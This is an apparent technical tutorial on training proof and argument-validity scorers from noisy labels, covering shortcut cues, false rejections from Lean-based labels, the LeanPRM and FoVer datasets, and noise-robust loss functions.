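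Even when the wording and labels are perfect, a scorer can learn patterns that come from how the problems were generated. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained BERT to decide whether a fact follows from simple rules written in fixed templates. The problems were generated in two ways. "Rule-priority" sampling picks facts and rules at random, then works out what follows. "Label-priority" sampling first decides which facts are true, then picks rules consistent with them. Either method can produce every possible problem. The table gives accuracy on problems that need six steps of reasoning.

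| Training data | Rule-priority test | Label-priority test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | 69.2% | 99.0% |

Training on both methods together gave 95.6% accuracy on a similar mixture, but only 55.2% on a slightly altered version of label-priority sampling. BERT is large enough to solve all these problems, since Zhang and colleagues constructed parameters by hand that do so, but training produced different parameters.

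One feature the model used was the number of rules. Adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with more rules have provable answers more often. In one sample of rule-priority problems with 80 rules, 92.7% were provable. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the labels for each number of rules up to 80, accuracy on six-step label-priority problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Balancing several such features at once soon becomes impractical. For one combination of three features, they would have had to generate at least 56 times as many problems.

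*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) creates the same kind of data with less work. It removes facts or rules from a provable problem until the answer no longer follows, then pairs the result with the original. The two problems have nearly the same surface statistics but opposite labels. This weakens the surface clues to the label, although the paper says a model may still exploit more complicated ones.

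A failure on new data could come from the wording or from the formula generator. A developer can tell which by testing the scorer on the same formulas in new words, and then on new formulas in the old words.

### Accuracy by phrase and formula pattern

To find quirks that nobody suspected, the developer computes accuracy on clean labels separately for each connective phrase, quantifier phrase and formula pattern. A random clean test set of 1,000 arguments would contain only about 40 that depend on an "if" in the middle of a sentence. Getting all of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by only about 4 points, but the breakdown would show 0% accuracy on those arguments.

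The groups should be narrow. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced". BERT correctly labeled the inference to "the doctor resigned" as invalid 49% of the time, but never did so for the inference to "the lawyer danced". A single score for all conditionals would have hidden this difference.

However, very narrow groups produce false alarms. If a scorer is 90% accurate everywhere and the developer checks 100 groups of 30 arguments, its measured accuracy will be 77% or less on two or three groups by chance. It's best to retest suspicious groups on new arguments.

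The breakdown is somewhat useful even without clean labels. In the example with 100,000 arguments, the scorer that learned the reversal matches 65% of the noisy labels in the "if" group and the correct scorer matches 35%, while both match every label elsewhere. Either figure is a good reason to read some arguments from that group. But if the verbalizer had reversed 95% of these sentences, the scorer that learned the reversal would match 95% of the group's labels, which is too high to prompt anyone to check.

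### A scorer that sees only the conclusion

A developer can test for quirks by training a second model on only the conclusions and their labels. Whether a conclusion follows depends on the premises, so this model should do no better than chance. Researchers ran the same test on entailment datasets in 2018. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) recounts that models could often predict the label from one of the two sentences. For instance, a conclusion containing "not" was more likely to contradict its premise. Later training methods reduced or avoided the dependence on such cues, even with the biased data.

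On a balanced test set of 1,000 arguments, chance is 50% with a standard error of 1.6 points, so 55% accuracy from the conclusion-only model would be a clear warning about the dataset. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news collection, likewise treats similar tests as an easily obtained sign that the benchmark needs scrutiny. The developer can check whether the full scorer uses the clue by testing it on the arguments that the conclusion-only model gets wrong. If the scorer's accuracy is much lower on those arguments, it probably uses the clue.

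If a model that sees only the conclusion scores at chance, that rules out only clues in the conclusion. This test can't detect the reversed "if", because "the alarm sounds" is the conclusion of both valid and invalid arguments, and it would not have found the effect of the number of rules. Separate models that see only the premises, or only simple counts such as length and number of premises, can detect some of the clues it misses.

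A quicker variant deletes part of the input to an existing scorer. Xu, Dong and colleagues did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), using models that score solutions to math problems. Each scorer chose the best of several solutions when given the original question, no question, or a question from another problem. The figures are average accuracy over four sets of problems.

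| Solutions | No selection | Question present | Question missing | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| 8 from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that these scorers mostly measure whether a solution is internally coherent and make little use of the question. The second row supports this only partly. The scorer kept about 70% of the benefit of selection without the question but lost all of it when given the wrong question, so it does use the question when there is one. A worked solution also tends to repeat the numbers and conditions of its problem, so deleting the question removes less information than it seems to.

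Deleting the premises from a short argument that states them once removes everything the conclusion depends on. If a validity scorer still ranks valid arguments above invalid ones after the deletion, it must be using some other clue. The test is much less informative for a long proof that restates its premises.

### Wording that announces the error

Sometimes the text reveals the label. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a language model write each proof both in prose and in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. They used Lean's checks of the formal steps to label the prose steps, then trained a step-level scorer on those labels.

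Some of the failing steps contained words that revealed the error, such as "unjustified", "invalid" or "does not follow". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every incorrect proof whose first failing step contained such wording. This filter removed 55.2% of the incorrect proofs from an earlier "joint" generation procedure, but only 2.3% of those from a blind procedure, in which the model wrote its proof without seeing any output from Lean.

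With the earlier data, a scorer could have judged many proofs without checking their logic. Suppose half of the proofs are incorrect, 55.2% of the incorrect ones contain such a phrase, and no correct proof does. Marking a proof incorrect whenever it contains such a phrase would then give the right verdict on 77.6% of proofs. If only 2.3% of the incorrect proofs contained one, the same rule would be right on only 51% of proofs.

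A scorer trained this way would do well on held-out proofs from the same procedure but miss errors that a proof's author hadn't noticed, which are the ones a user needs it to find. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that current step-level scorers often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. The paper attributes this partly to noisy labels and to training sets with many more correct steps than incorrect ones, so telltale wording may not be the cause in those scorers.

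A list of phrases won't catch every admission of a flaw. One proof that stayed in the LeanPRM data needs a number larger than an arbitrary bound but uses 1, with the step labelled "the weak point of this attempted construction". The filter removes only incorrect proofs, so it could also make a word like "false" a slight sign that a proof is correct. An easy way to check for both problems is to train a simple model on word counts and look at which words most affect its predictions.

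The origin of a problem can also reveal the label. Of the LeanPRM proofs for one large collection of problems, 75% are incorrect, compared with 6% for another. Guessing the label from the collection alone would be right for about 85% of all the proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed this clue from the training data by repeating proofs until each collection had as many correct as incorrect ones. This required repeating each of the few incorrect proofs in the second collection about 17 times, which makes them easier to memorize.

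### Learned rules and memorized mistakes

When a scorer reproduces a wrong training label, it may have learned a quirk or just memorized that example. Memorized mistakes can be fairly harmless. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with random wrong answers. At the end of training, the model reproduced nearly all the wrong answers but still solved nearly all new additions.

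By training step 4,000, the model gave the right first digit for almost all of the mislabeled additions, although it had never seen the right answers to them. It began switching to the wrong answers only after step 5,000. Even then, in about half of these cases, a middle layer pointed to the correct digit before a later layer replaced it. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?"

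They chose the wrong answers at random, so there was no faulty rule to learn, but their method of scoring the mislabeled examples, the same examples with corrected labels and new examples separately is a good way to tell memorized mistakes from a quirk. For a validity scorer, the results would look roughly like this:

| Arguments to score | Memorized mistakes | Learned quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled training arguments | wrong | wrong |
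| The same arguments with new names and nouns | mostly right | wrong |
| New arguments with the same phrase | right | wrong |
| New arguments with a related phrase, such as "provided that" | right | wrong only if the rule has spread |

A developer can't tell the two cases apart from the training data in the first row. A large scorer may also do both, reversing "if" in general and memorizing the 1,400 correctly labeled arguments as exceptions. It would then match every training label and still get every new argument of that type wrong.

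Running the new arguments through the starting model and several saved versions of the scorer shows how accuracy changes during training. If accuracy on arguments with "if" starts high and then falls, the labels are the likely cause. If it is low from the start, the model may never have learned the construction, and correcting the labels may not be enough.

The same distinction arises after a repair. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the MNLI training data, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. To check whether the models had only memorized the templates, the researchers retrained them without some sentence types and tested them on those types. BERT did well on some of the omitted types, including sentences that begin with adverbs like "certainly" and "probably". But when the added examples included passive premises that didn't entail their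 conclusions and none that did, BERT's accuracy on passive premises that did was 0%. It had apparently learned that a passive premise never entails the conclusion. A developer who adds corrected arguments about "if" could likewise create a new quirk if nearly all of them have the same label.

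## Valid arguments scored as invalid

A scorer can also become too strict in general, rejecting many kinds of valid arguments rather than only those that contain a particular phrase. Labels from proof checkers make this more likely, because a formal check can fail for reasons unrelated to the argument's validity.

### Why a failed check is weak evidence

The prover in the alarm and door example found a real counterexample to its formula, and the only error was in the translation. Many pipelines instead give a written proof to a proof assistant such as Lean, without looking for a counterexample, and count the argument as invalid if Lean rejects the proof. But Lean also rejects proofs for a misspelled name, a missing type, or a step that its automation is too weak to finish. A timeout doesn't show that an argument is invalid either, so pipelines that record timeouts as "invalid" will mislabel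 some valid arguments.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give an example from the pool of proofs behind LeanPRM, a five-step proof that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. The third step uses the true fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m. The Lean line paired with that step named the fact in a form that their version of Lean's library didn't accept, so the check failed. Their rule marks the first failing step and every later step as incorrect, so this naming error put false-invalid labels on the last three steps.

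Failures like this are common. *Safe* (2025), a paper on a system that checks math solutions step by step, reports that 30,809 of 43,652 steps (about 71%) became statements with valid Lean syntax. A language model judged that 81% of those statements kept the meaning of the original step. So only about 57% of the steps had a usable formal version, before any attempt to prove them. Because of this, the system doesn't reject a step just because no proof is found.

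In *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed 137 proofs from user studies of a Lean-based proof assistant and judged 56 of them fully correct. The system had marked 11 of the 56 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it rejected 27% of the correct proofs (95% interval 17% to 40%).

Passing a check doesn't guarantee a correct label either. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a first run in which all five Lean files compiled because they were empty. *FaithSieve* (2026) notes that a strong prover may prove a broader claim directly and so miss an error in the step it was supposed to check. Builders have to look for both wrong passes and wrong failures, but in LeanPRM the failures were much less reliable than the passes.

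### Measuring false rejection

The false-rejection rate is the share of valid arguments that a scorer rejects at the threshold its users will apply. Developers measure it on a clean set. The rate means little by itself, because a scorer that accepts everything has a false-rejection rate of zero. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines the goal as rejecting as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping Pr[reject | valid] at or below a small tolerance τ.

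*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for language models that judged 888 proofs in advanced mathematics. Experts had already decided which proofs were valid.

| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 21.1% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% |
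| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 65.0% |

If at most 5% of valid proofs may be scored as invalid, gpt-oss-120b is the best choice in this table, although it misses most of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejects fewer valid proofs than GPT-5.2 and catches more invalid ones, so a scorer can catch more errors without being stricter on valid proofs.

The developer should break this rate down by phrase and formula pattern, as with accuracy, and report ambiguous arguments separately. Comparing the rate with that of the untrained starting model again helps show whether training caused the rejections. The developer should also check whether lowering the threshold would be enough to fix them.

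Showing that a rate is small takes a fairly large sample. If a scorer rejects 5 of 200 valid arguments, the interval is 1.1% to 5.7%, which doesn't establish a rate below 5%. With 10 rejections out of 400, the interval is 1.4% to 4.5%.

A step-level scorer that rejects few valid steps can still reject many valid proofs. LeanPRM proofs average about 14 steps, and a scorer that wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, independently of one another, would reject about 25% of valid proofs of that length. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports the average number of false errors per proof, which makes this excessive strictness easier to see.

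Labels should also distinguish "not verified" from "wrong". *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that rejects a proof if it finds a flaw or if it makes no progress on the open steps in five consecutive attempts. On 21 research-level proofs, it rejected every invalid one and failed to verify 3 valid ones. Failing to verify some valid proofs may be acceptable for a cautious reviewer, but training labels made from these verdicts would mark those 3 proofs "invalid".

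### How LeanPRM sorts failed checks

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tried to separate mathematical errors from formal ones before training. They started with about 17,800 theorem statements. Claude models wrote the proofs by the blind procedure, pairing each prose step with a line of Lean. A second model call then read Lean's output and chose one of four verdicts:

- "Correct" if Lean accepted the proof and the prose matched it.
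- "Reasoning error" if the mathematics was false, unjustified or incomplete. The model named the first failing step and gave it one of ten error classes.
- "Repair" if only the formal syntax was wrong. The model had one attempt to fix it, and the proof stayed only if it then compiled.
- "Discard" if the statement made no sense, the output was malformed, or the prose and the Lean code described different mathematics.

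The repair instructions forbid changing a step's strategy or giving Lean's automation an extra hint, so a valid step can still fail because the chosen command was too weak. Four of the ten error classes cover such failures, including reversed rewrites and commands that can't do what the proof requires. The other six cover mathematical errors.

### Two audits by a model

To check the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, read 100 proofs without seeing their labels and name the first incorrect step, if there was one. It gave 99 usable answers. It found an error in 1 of the 52 proofs labeled correct (about 2%, interval 0.3% to 10%) and no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect (about 43%, interval 30% to 57%).

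The paper doesn't convert the audit results into a false-invalid rate, but we can estimate it roughly. The dataset's sizes before and after filtering imply a pool of about 6,370 proofs labeled correct and 6,640 labeled incorrect. If the audited shares hold across the pool, about 31% of its valid proofs were labeled incorrect.

In a second audit, the same judge looked at 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes and decided whether each step was true and adequately justified.

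| Error class | Kind | Judged valid | Share of incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | formal | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Theorem misapplication | formal | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other | formal | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Automation misuse | formal | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | mathematical | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound | mathematical | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

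They then removed every proof whose first failure was in a formal class, about 36% of the incorrect proofs. This left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps, and 4,264 of the proofs were incorrect. The filter discards some real errors, such as the 7 automation failures in which the judge found a fault, but that seems acceptable because it removes so many wrong labels.

Many wrong labels probably remain. In each of the two largest classes that survived the filter, the judge rated 13 of 30 flagged steps valid, or 43% (27% to 61%). Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these steps failed in Lean for formal reasons and that the sorting model misclassified them as mathematical errors. The two classes make up about half of the remaining proofs labeled incorrect, and the audit did not cover the other four mathematical classes. If every label in those four is right, about 22% of the remaining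 "incorrect" proofs, or roughly 900, have a valid step marked as their first error. If wrong labels are as common there as in the two audited classes, the figure is 43%, or roughly 1,800. Some of these proofs may contain a real error at another step, so the label for the whole proof would still be right.

No person checked these judgments, and they may be wrong in either direction. The Claude model that Kong and colleagues tested accepted 62% of invalid proofs. If the newer Claude judge is similarly lenient, fewer of the flagged steps are valid than were judged valid. But the second audit's prompt said that a proof checker had flagged the step as incorrect, which could have biased the judge toward finding errors. The audit included no unflagged steps for comparison. Two mathematicians could read the 60 steps from the mathematical classes with little effort, which would resolve much of this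 uncertainty.

### Results against human labels

Despite these errors, the labels were useful. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LeanPRM and on PRM800K, which has about 800,000 human step labels. Each run used the same settings and 500 updates, enough to go through LeanPRM about three times but cover less than half of PRM800K. The scores below are percentages, and each benchmark has its own metric.

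| Benchmark | Untrained | PRM800K | LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (200 held-out proofs) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench (first error in a solution) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench (short math solutions) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The gain on LeanPRM-Bench is the least convincing, because those proofs come from the same pipeline as the training data. The LeanPRM verifier scores 3 points above Claude Sonnet 5 there, but 10 points below it on Hard2Verify and 14 below it on IMO-GradingBench. Four commercial models all disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of LeanPRM-Bench's 200 proofs. Those proofs may be hard, but this shared disagreement among strong models is also a reason to recheck the labels. The results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better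 evidence that the verifier learned something general.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also used the verifiers to choose among 16 proofs of each olympiad problem. The LeanPRM verifier chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for random choice. The gain is small and comes from only 30 problems. The PRM800K verifier did poorly because it accepted about 79% of the proofs, when only 30% were correct.

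On ProcessBench, the LeanPRM verifier is 8.1 points behind and barely better than the untrained model. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on errors, so it doesn't determine the false-rejection rate. A score of 75% could come from 75% accuracy on both, or from accepting 60% of the correct solutions and locating every error.

The training reward explains how false-invalid labels could make the verifier strict. For a proof labeled incorrect, the reward is

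0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of incorrect steps rejected) + 0.3 if the overall verdict matches the label

Multiplying the two shares prevents the verifier from earning the step reward by giving every step the same label. But if a valid proof is labeled invalid, a verifier that accepts every step earns 0, because it has rejected none of the steps labeled incorrect and its verdict doesn't match the label. It would earn the full reward of 1 by rejecting the valid step that was labeled incorrect and every step after it.

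The benefit of the filter is unknown because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train separate verifiers on the filtered and unfiltered data with equal budgets. Their longer run trained a verifier for 532 updates on proofs from an earlier procedure, 750 on the unfiltered pool and 300 on the filtered data. This verifier scored higher than the 500-update verifier on every benchmark except ProcessBench, where the score fell to 72.6%, but the two runs differed in both training data and length.

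### Training on symbols alone

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided translation errors by leaving the training text in symbols. Its dataset, built with a method called FoVer, has 40,000 labeled steps, half of them incorrect. For 20,000 steps, language models solved logic problems written as formulas, and the solver Z3 checked each inference. For the other 20,000, the proof assistant Isabelle checked formal proofs about school-level word problems.

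FoVer labels each step separately, treating the earlier steps as correct. If a problem's premises are A → B, B → C and A, a step that infers C from B and A → B is incorrect, even though C follows from the full set of premises. Later steps can still be labeled correct, so one wrong label doesn't spread through the rest of the proof as it does in LeanPRM.

Kamoi and colleagues also discarded proofs with invalid syntax instead of labeling them incorrect. Some of the Isabelle labels may still be wrongly marked invalid, because the sample proofs use Isabelle's simplifier to justify each step, and a true step would fail if the simplifier couldn't derive it. The Z3 labels are less likely to have this problem because Z3 tests the inference itself rather than one particular way of proving it.

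Training on symbols improved the scoring of ordinary math solutions. On ProcessBench, Kamoi and colleagues measured the chance that a correct step scores higher than an incorrect one. It rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't change it. The gains therefore don't rule out that the scorers became stricter.

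The results on logic in ordinary language are less clear. Each scorer chose the best of seven solutions to problems from FOLIO and from LogicNLI, another logic benchmark.

| Starting model | FOLIO before | FOLIO after | LogicNLI before | LogicNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.0% | 63.5% | 44.4% | 49.6% |

The FOLIO percentages are consistent with a test set of about 200 problems, so Llama got about three more problems right and Qwen about one fewer. FOLIO's label errors could easily affect more problems than that.

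Kamoi and colleagues also found a correct step that the trained scorer marked down. The problem asks for the integer x with 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9, and the solution rounds the upper bound 5.444… to 5.44. The rounding is valid because x is an integer, although x < 5.444… doesn't imply x < 5.44 for all real numbers. The untrained Llama model gave this step a score of 1.00, and the trained one gave it 0.68. The step would still pass at a threshold of 0.5, but Kamoi and colleagues score a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so 0.68 could lower a correct solution's ranking. They suggest that training on formal labels may make scorers "overly strict", although one example can't show how often this happens.

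### Telling the causes of strictness apart

LeanPRM's verifier and FoVer's scorer probably reject valid arguments for different reasons. FoVer's training text has no verbalization errors, and its scorer is given prose only after training, so the low score for rounding may come from applying what it learned from exact formal text to informal writing. This explanation is much less likely for LeanPRM's verifier, which is trained on prose. Its strictness could come from wrong labels that survived the filter, or from a stricter convention about what a proof has to justify.

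LeanPRM labels a true but unjustified step as incorrect, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. LeanPRM also labels the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect, even if the step is harmless. In one such proof, the last of nineteen steps only defines S as a sum. The verifier from the longer run rejected that step, consistent with its labels, while every other system tested accepted the whole proof.

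Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference explains most of the weak ProcessBench result. As evidence, they counted how often the verifier from the longer run flagged a step before the one ProcessBench marks as the first error. The count rose from 158 after 532 updates to 236 after 1,282 and 379 after 1,332. They caution that the data changed during the run and that they haven't tested the explanation directly.

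The last rise in early flags, of 143, came in the first 50 updates on the filtered data, which had cleaner labels and by their account of the training stages began after update 1,282. If false-invalid labels of the formal kind had caused the early flags, removing those labels should have lowered the count or at least slowed its growth. The filter also raised the share of "unjustified assumption" among the incorrect proofs from 21% to about 33%, which would teach the verifier to demand more justification. This favors the convention over the wrong labels as the explanation for the early flags, but many labels in the "unjustified assumption" class may themselves be wrong. The solutions with early flags also contain an error later, so these counts don't measure how often the verifier rejects a fully correct solution.

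A developer can investigate the cause by rewriting valid arguments that the scorer rejects:

- Add the missing justification. If the scorer now accepts the argument, it probably follows a stricter convention.
- For a scorer trained on formulas, write the argument in symbols. If it accepts the symbols and rejects the prose, the problem is transfer from formal to informal text.
- If the scorer still rejects a fully justified argument in the style it was trained on, look for similar arguments with false-invalid labels in the training data.

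Correcting labels won't help if they consistently follow a convention that the users don't want. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a verifier that rejected two valid solutions because they reused a line of reasoning without stating the analogy. A teacher might want that strictness, but someone filtering training text for validity probably wouldn't.

Strictness can also come from something other than formal labels. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied general language models that they had not trained as verifiers. One model rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because of which side was treated as the length, although the area is the same either way. The researchers could make a verifier stricter or more lenient by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations as it began to assess each step. When they did this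 uniformly, catching more errors generally meant accepting fewer correct solutions.

Kong and colleagues warn that experts' labels for difficult proofs are mostly negative, which can bias a verifier toward rejection. They added about 1,200 repaired proofs as positive examples to balance roughly 2,000 expert annotations. Their final system runs its verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. If each run wrongly rejected 5% of valid proofs and the runs were independent, this rule would reject 34% of them. Real runs tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual rate should be lower. Developers should still measure false rejection with the decision rule that users will apply.

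### Arguments that are valid on one reading

The argument "Either the alarm sounds or the door is locked. The alarm sounds. So the door is not locked" is valid if "either…or" means exactly one of the two and invalid if it allows both. A scorer that rejects it may be too strict, or it may be using the inclusive reading. Scoring the argument once with each reading spelled out in the first premise shows which explanation is right.

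| First premise | Exclusive reader | Inclusive reader | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either the alarm sounds or the door is locked | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| …but not both | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| …or both | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The strict scorer and the inclusive reader differ only in the middle row. A developer should therefore count a rejection of the "but not both" version as a false rejection. Rejecting the original counts as one only if "either…or" is exclusive by the dataset's convention.

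Without such a convention, ambiguous arguments need to be reported separately. Suppose a clean set has 340 arguments that are valid on every reading and 60 that are valid on only one, and the scorer rejects 17 of the 340 and 30 of the 60. The false-rejection rate is 12% if all 400 count as valid, but 5% on the unambiguous arguments alone. In *LeanSide*, the experts found only 4 of 1,159 steps too ambiguous to judge, so a checker of mathematical prose can almost ignore such cases. In the FOLIO audit, however, about 18% of the entries were ambiguous.

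The right score for an ambiguous argument is less obvious. If 70% of readers take "either…or" as exclusive, 0.7 is a reasonable estimate of the fraction of readers who would call the argument valid. But the scorer might also give 0.7 to a long, unambiguous argument that is hard for it to score, and a user can't tell from the score whether the argument is ambiguous or just difficult. Scoring each reading separately gives more information. A user who must not accept an invalid argument can use the lowest score, and one who wants to judge what the writer meant can ask which reading was intended.

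The same method works for unstated assumptions. For the P-FOLIO proof about the monitors, a developer would score the argument as written and again with the added premise that LG34 is a monitor. If the scorer rejects the original but accepts the longer version, it is applying a strict standard consistently, and the users have to decide whether they want that standard. If it rejects both, it has made a mistake.

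## Training with losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer who can't correct the labels can change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage. The methods for this differ mainly in what they assume about the errors. The tests below all use general preference data or images, so their results may not carry over to validity scorers.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε. The loss for an argument labeled "valid" becomes

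−(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest at p = 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.1, raising the score above 0.9 increases the loss. That limits the extreme scores that come with memorization, but it doesn't undo the label errors. If a share q of similar texts is labeled "valid", the best score is ε + (1 − 2ε)q, which is closer to 0.5 than q is. For example, 10% uniform noise lowers a true probability of 0.95 to 0.86, and smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers that to about 0.79.

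The results in practice are mixed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained preference models on 40,000 pairs without adding any errors. Smoothing lowered accuracy on the RewardBench test set from 64.5% to 61.1% for one small Gemma model and raised it from 75.7% to 76.6% for another.

### Corrections that use known error rates

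If the developer knows ρv and ρi, the shares of valid and invalid arguments with the wrong label, the loss can take them into account. Forward correction changes the prediction. The scorer outputs p, its estimate that the text is truly valid, and training converts p into the probability that the text carries the label "valid":

s = ρi + (1 − ρv − ρi)p

The loss is −log s for a "valid" label and −log(1 − s) for an "invalid" one. Training fits s to the label frequencies, so with enough data p approaches the true probability. The correction also limits the loss from a single label. If ρv = 0.30, an "invalid" label on a text with p near 1 gives a loss of about −log 0.30, or 1.2, whereas the ordinary loss grows without limit as p approaches 1.

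Backward correction, which Natarajan and colleagues derived in 2013, changes the loss itself. Let Lv be the ordinary loss for the label "valid" and Li the ordinary loss for "invalid". The corrected losses are:

- for an example labeled "valid", [(1 − ρi)Lv − ρv Li] / (1 − ρv − ρi)
- for an example labeled "invalid", [(1 − ρv)Li − ρi Lv] / (1 − ρv − ρi)

These losses equal the loss on the true label when averaged over the random errors. With ρv = 0.30 and ρi = 0.02, a "valid" label gets a weight of 1.44 on Lv and −0.44 on Li, and an "invalid" label gets 1.03 on Li and −0.03 on Lv. The extra weight on "valid" labels makes up for the valid arguments that were mislabeled "invalid".

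Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied the same idea to preference pairs in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Let L(w,l) be the loss for the recorded order, in which w beats l, and L(l,w) the loss for the opposite order. If a share ε of the pairs is in the wrong order, the robust loss is

[(1 − ε)L(w,l) − εL(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε)

For ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and −0.1/0.8 = −0.125. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.95 to the true order of a pair. The ordinary loss is 0.05 on the true order and 3.00 on the reversed order. The robust loss is −0.32 if the recorded order is right and 3.36 if it is wrong. The average robust loss is 0.9 × (−0.32) + 0.1 × 3.36, or about 0.05, which is the clean loss.

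Label smoothing for pairs uses (1 − ε)L(w,l) + εL(l,w), where the second term has the opposite sign from the one in backward correction. As a result, on a pair that the model can memorize, smoothing with ε = 0.1 stops widening the gap between the two scores at 2.20, while backward correction keeps widening it indefinitely because its loss has no lower limit. Only similar pairs recorded in the opposite order limit the gap, and if each text appears once, a large network may be able to fit those pairs separately, so backward correction can encourage memorization.

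### Losses that don't need an error rate

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every z. Here z is the score gap in favor of the recorded order. If each pair has a probability ε of being in the wrong order, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same for every z, where z is the model's score multiplied by the label (+1 for valid, −1 for invalid). If every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, the errors only scale the expected value of a symmetric loss and add a constant. The same model therefore minimizes it with or without the errors, as long as ε is below one half, and the developer doesn't need to know ε. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), is symmetric. The ordinary log loss isn't, since ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is 1.39 when z is 0 and 3.10 when z is 3.

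The sigmoid loss also barely adjusts a pair's scores when they strongly contradict the label. At z = −4, the log loss pushes the scores with 98% of its full strength, while the sigmoid loss pushes with less than 2% of that strength. This helps when the label is wrong, but the model also learns little from correct labels on pairs it gets badly wrong.

Symmetric losses have two drawbacks for a validity scorer. They preserve the ranking but can't recover probabilities, as Nishimori and colleagues point out, so the scores need recalibration on clean data. Also, one-sided errors act like uniform ones only when the scorer is trained on pairs. A scorer trained on single arguments with a symmetric loss has the same shifted threshold as one trained with the ordinary loss, so with ρv = 0.30 and ρi = 0.02 it rejects arguments whose true probability of being valid is below 0.71.

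Nishimori and colleagues first tested these losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the model had to score the larger digit higher. They trained a small image network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes and reversed pairs uniformly at random. The table gives average accuracy over five seeds. The ramp loss is a symmetric loss whose graph is made of straight lines, and the unhinged loss is 1 − z.

| Pairs reversed | Log loss | Unhinged | Sigmoid | Ramp |
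|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 77.7% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 61.6% | 68.8% | 70.8% |

Under uniform noise, the log loss should also keep the order right with unlimited data. Its fall to 58.3% probably happens because the model memorizes wrong labels over 100 passes, so a developer who trains a pretrained model for one or two passes would have less of this problem.

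### Giving suspect examples less weight

Other methods try to identify which examples are wrong. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes GAPO, which tests how fragile each preference is. GAPO trains language models on preference pairs without a separate preference model. The margin M of a pair is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the preferred reply, minus the same average for the rejected reply. At each step, GAPO does the following.

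1. It finds the small change to the model's parameters that would most reduce the average margin of the current batch.
2. It measures how far each pair's own margin M would fall under that change. This fall is the gap Γ.
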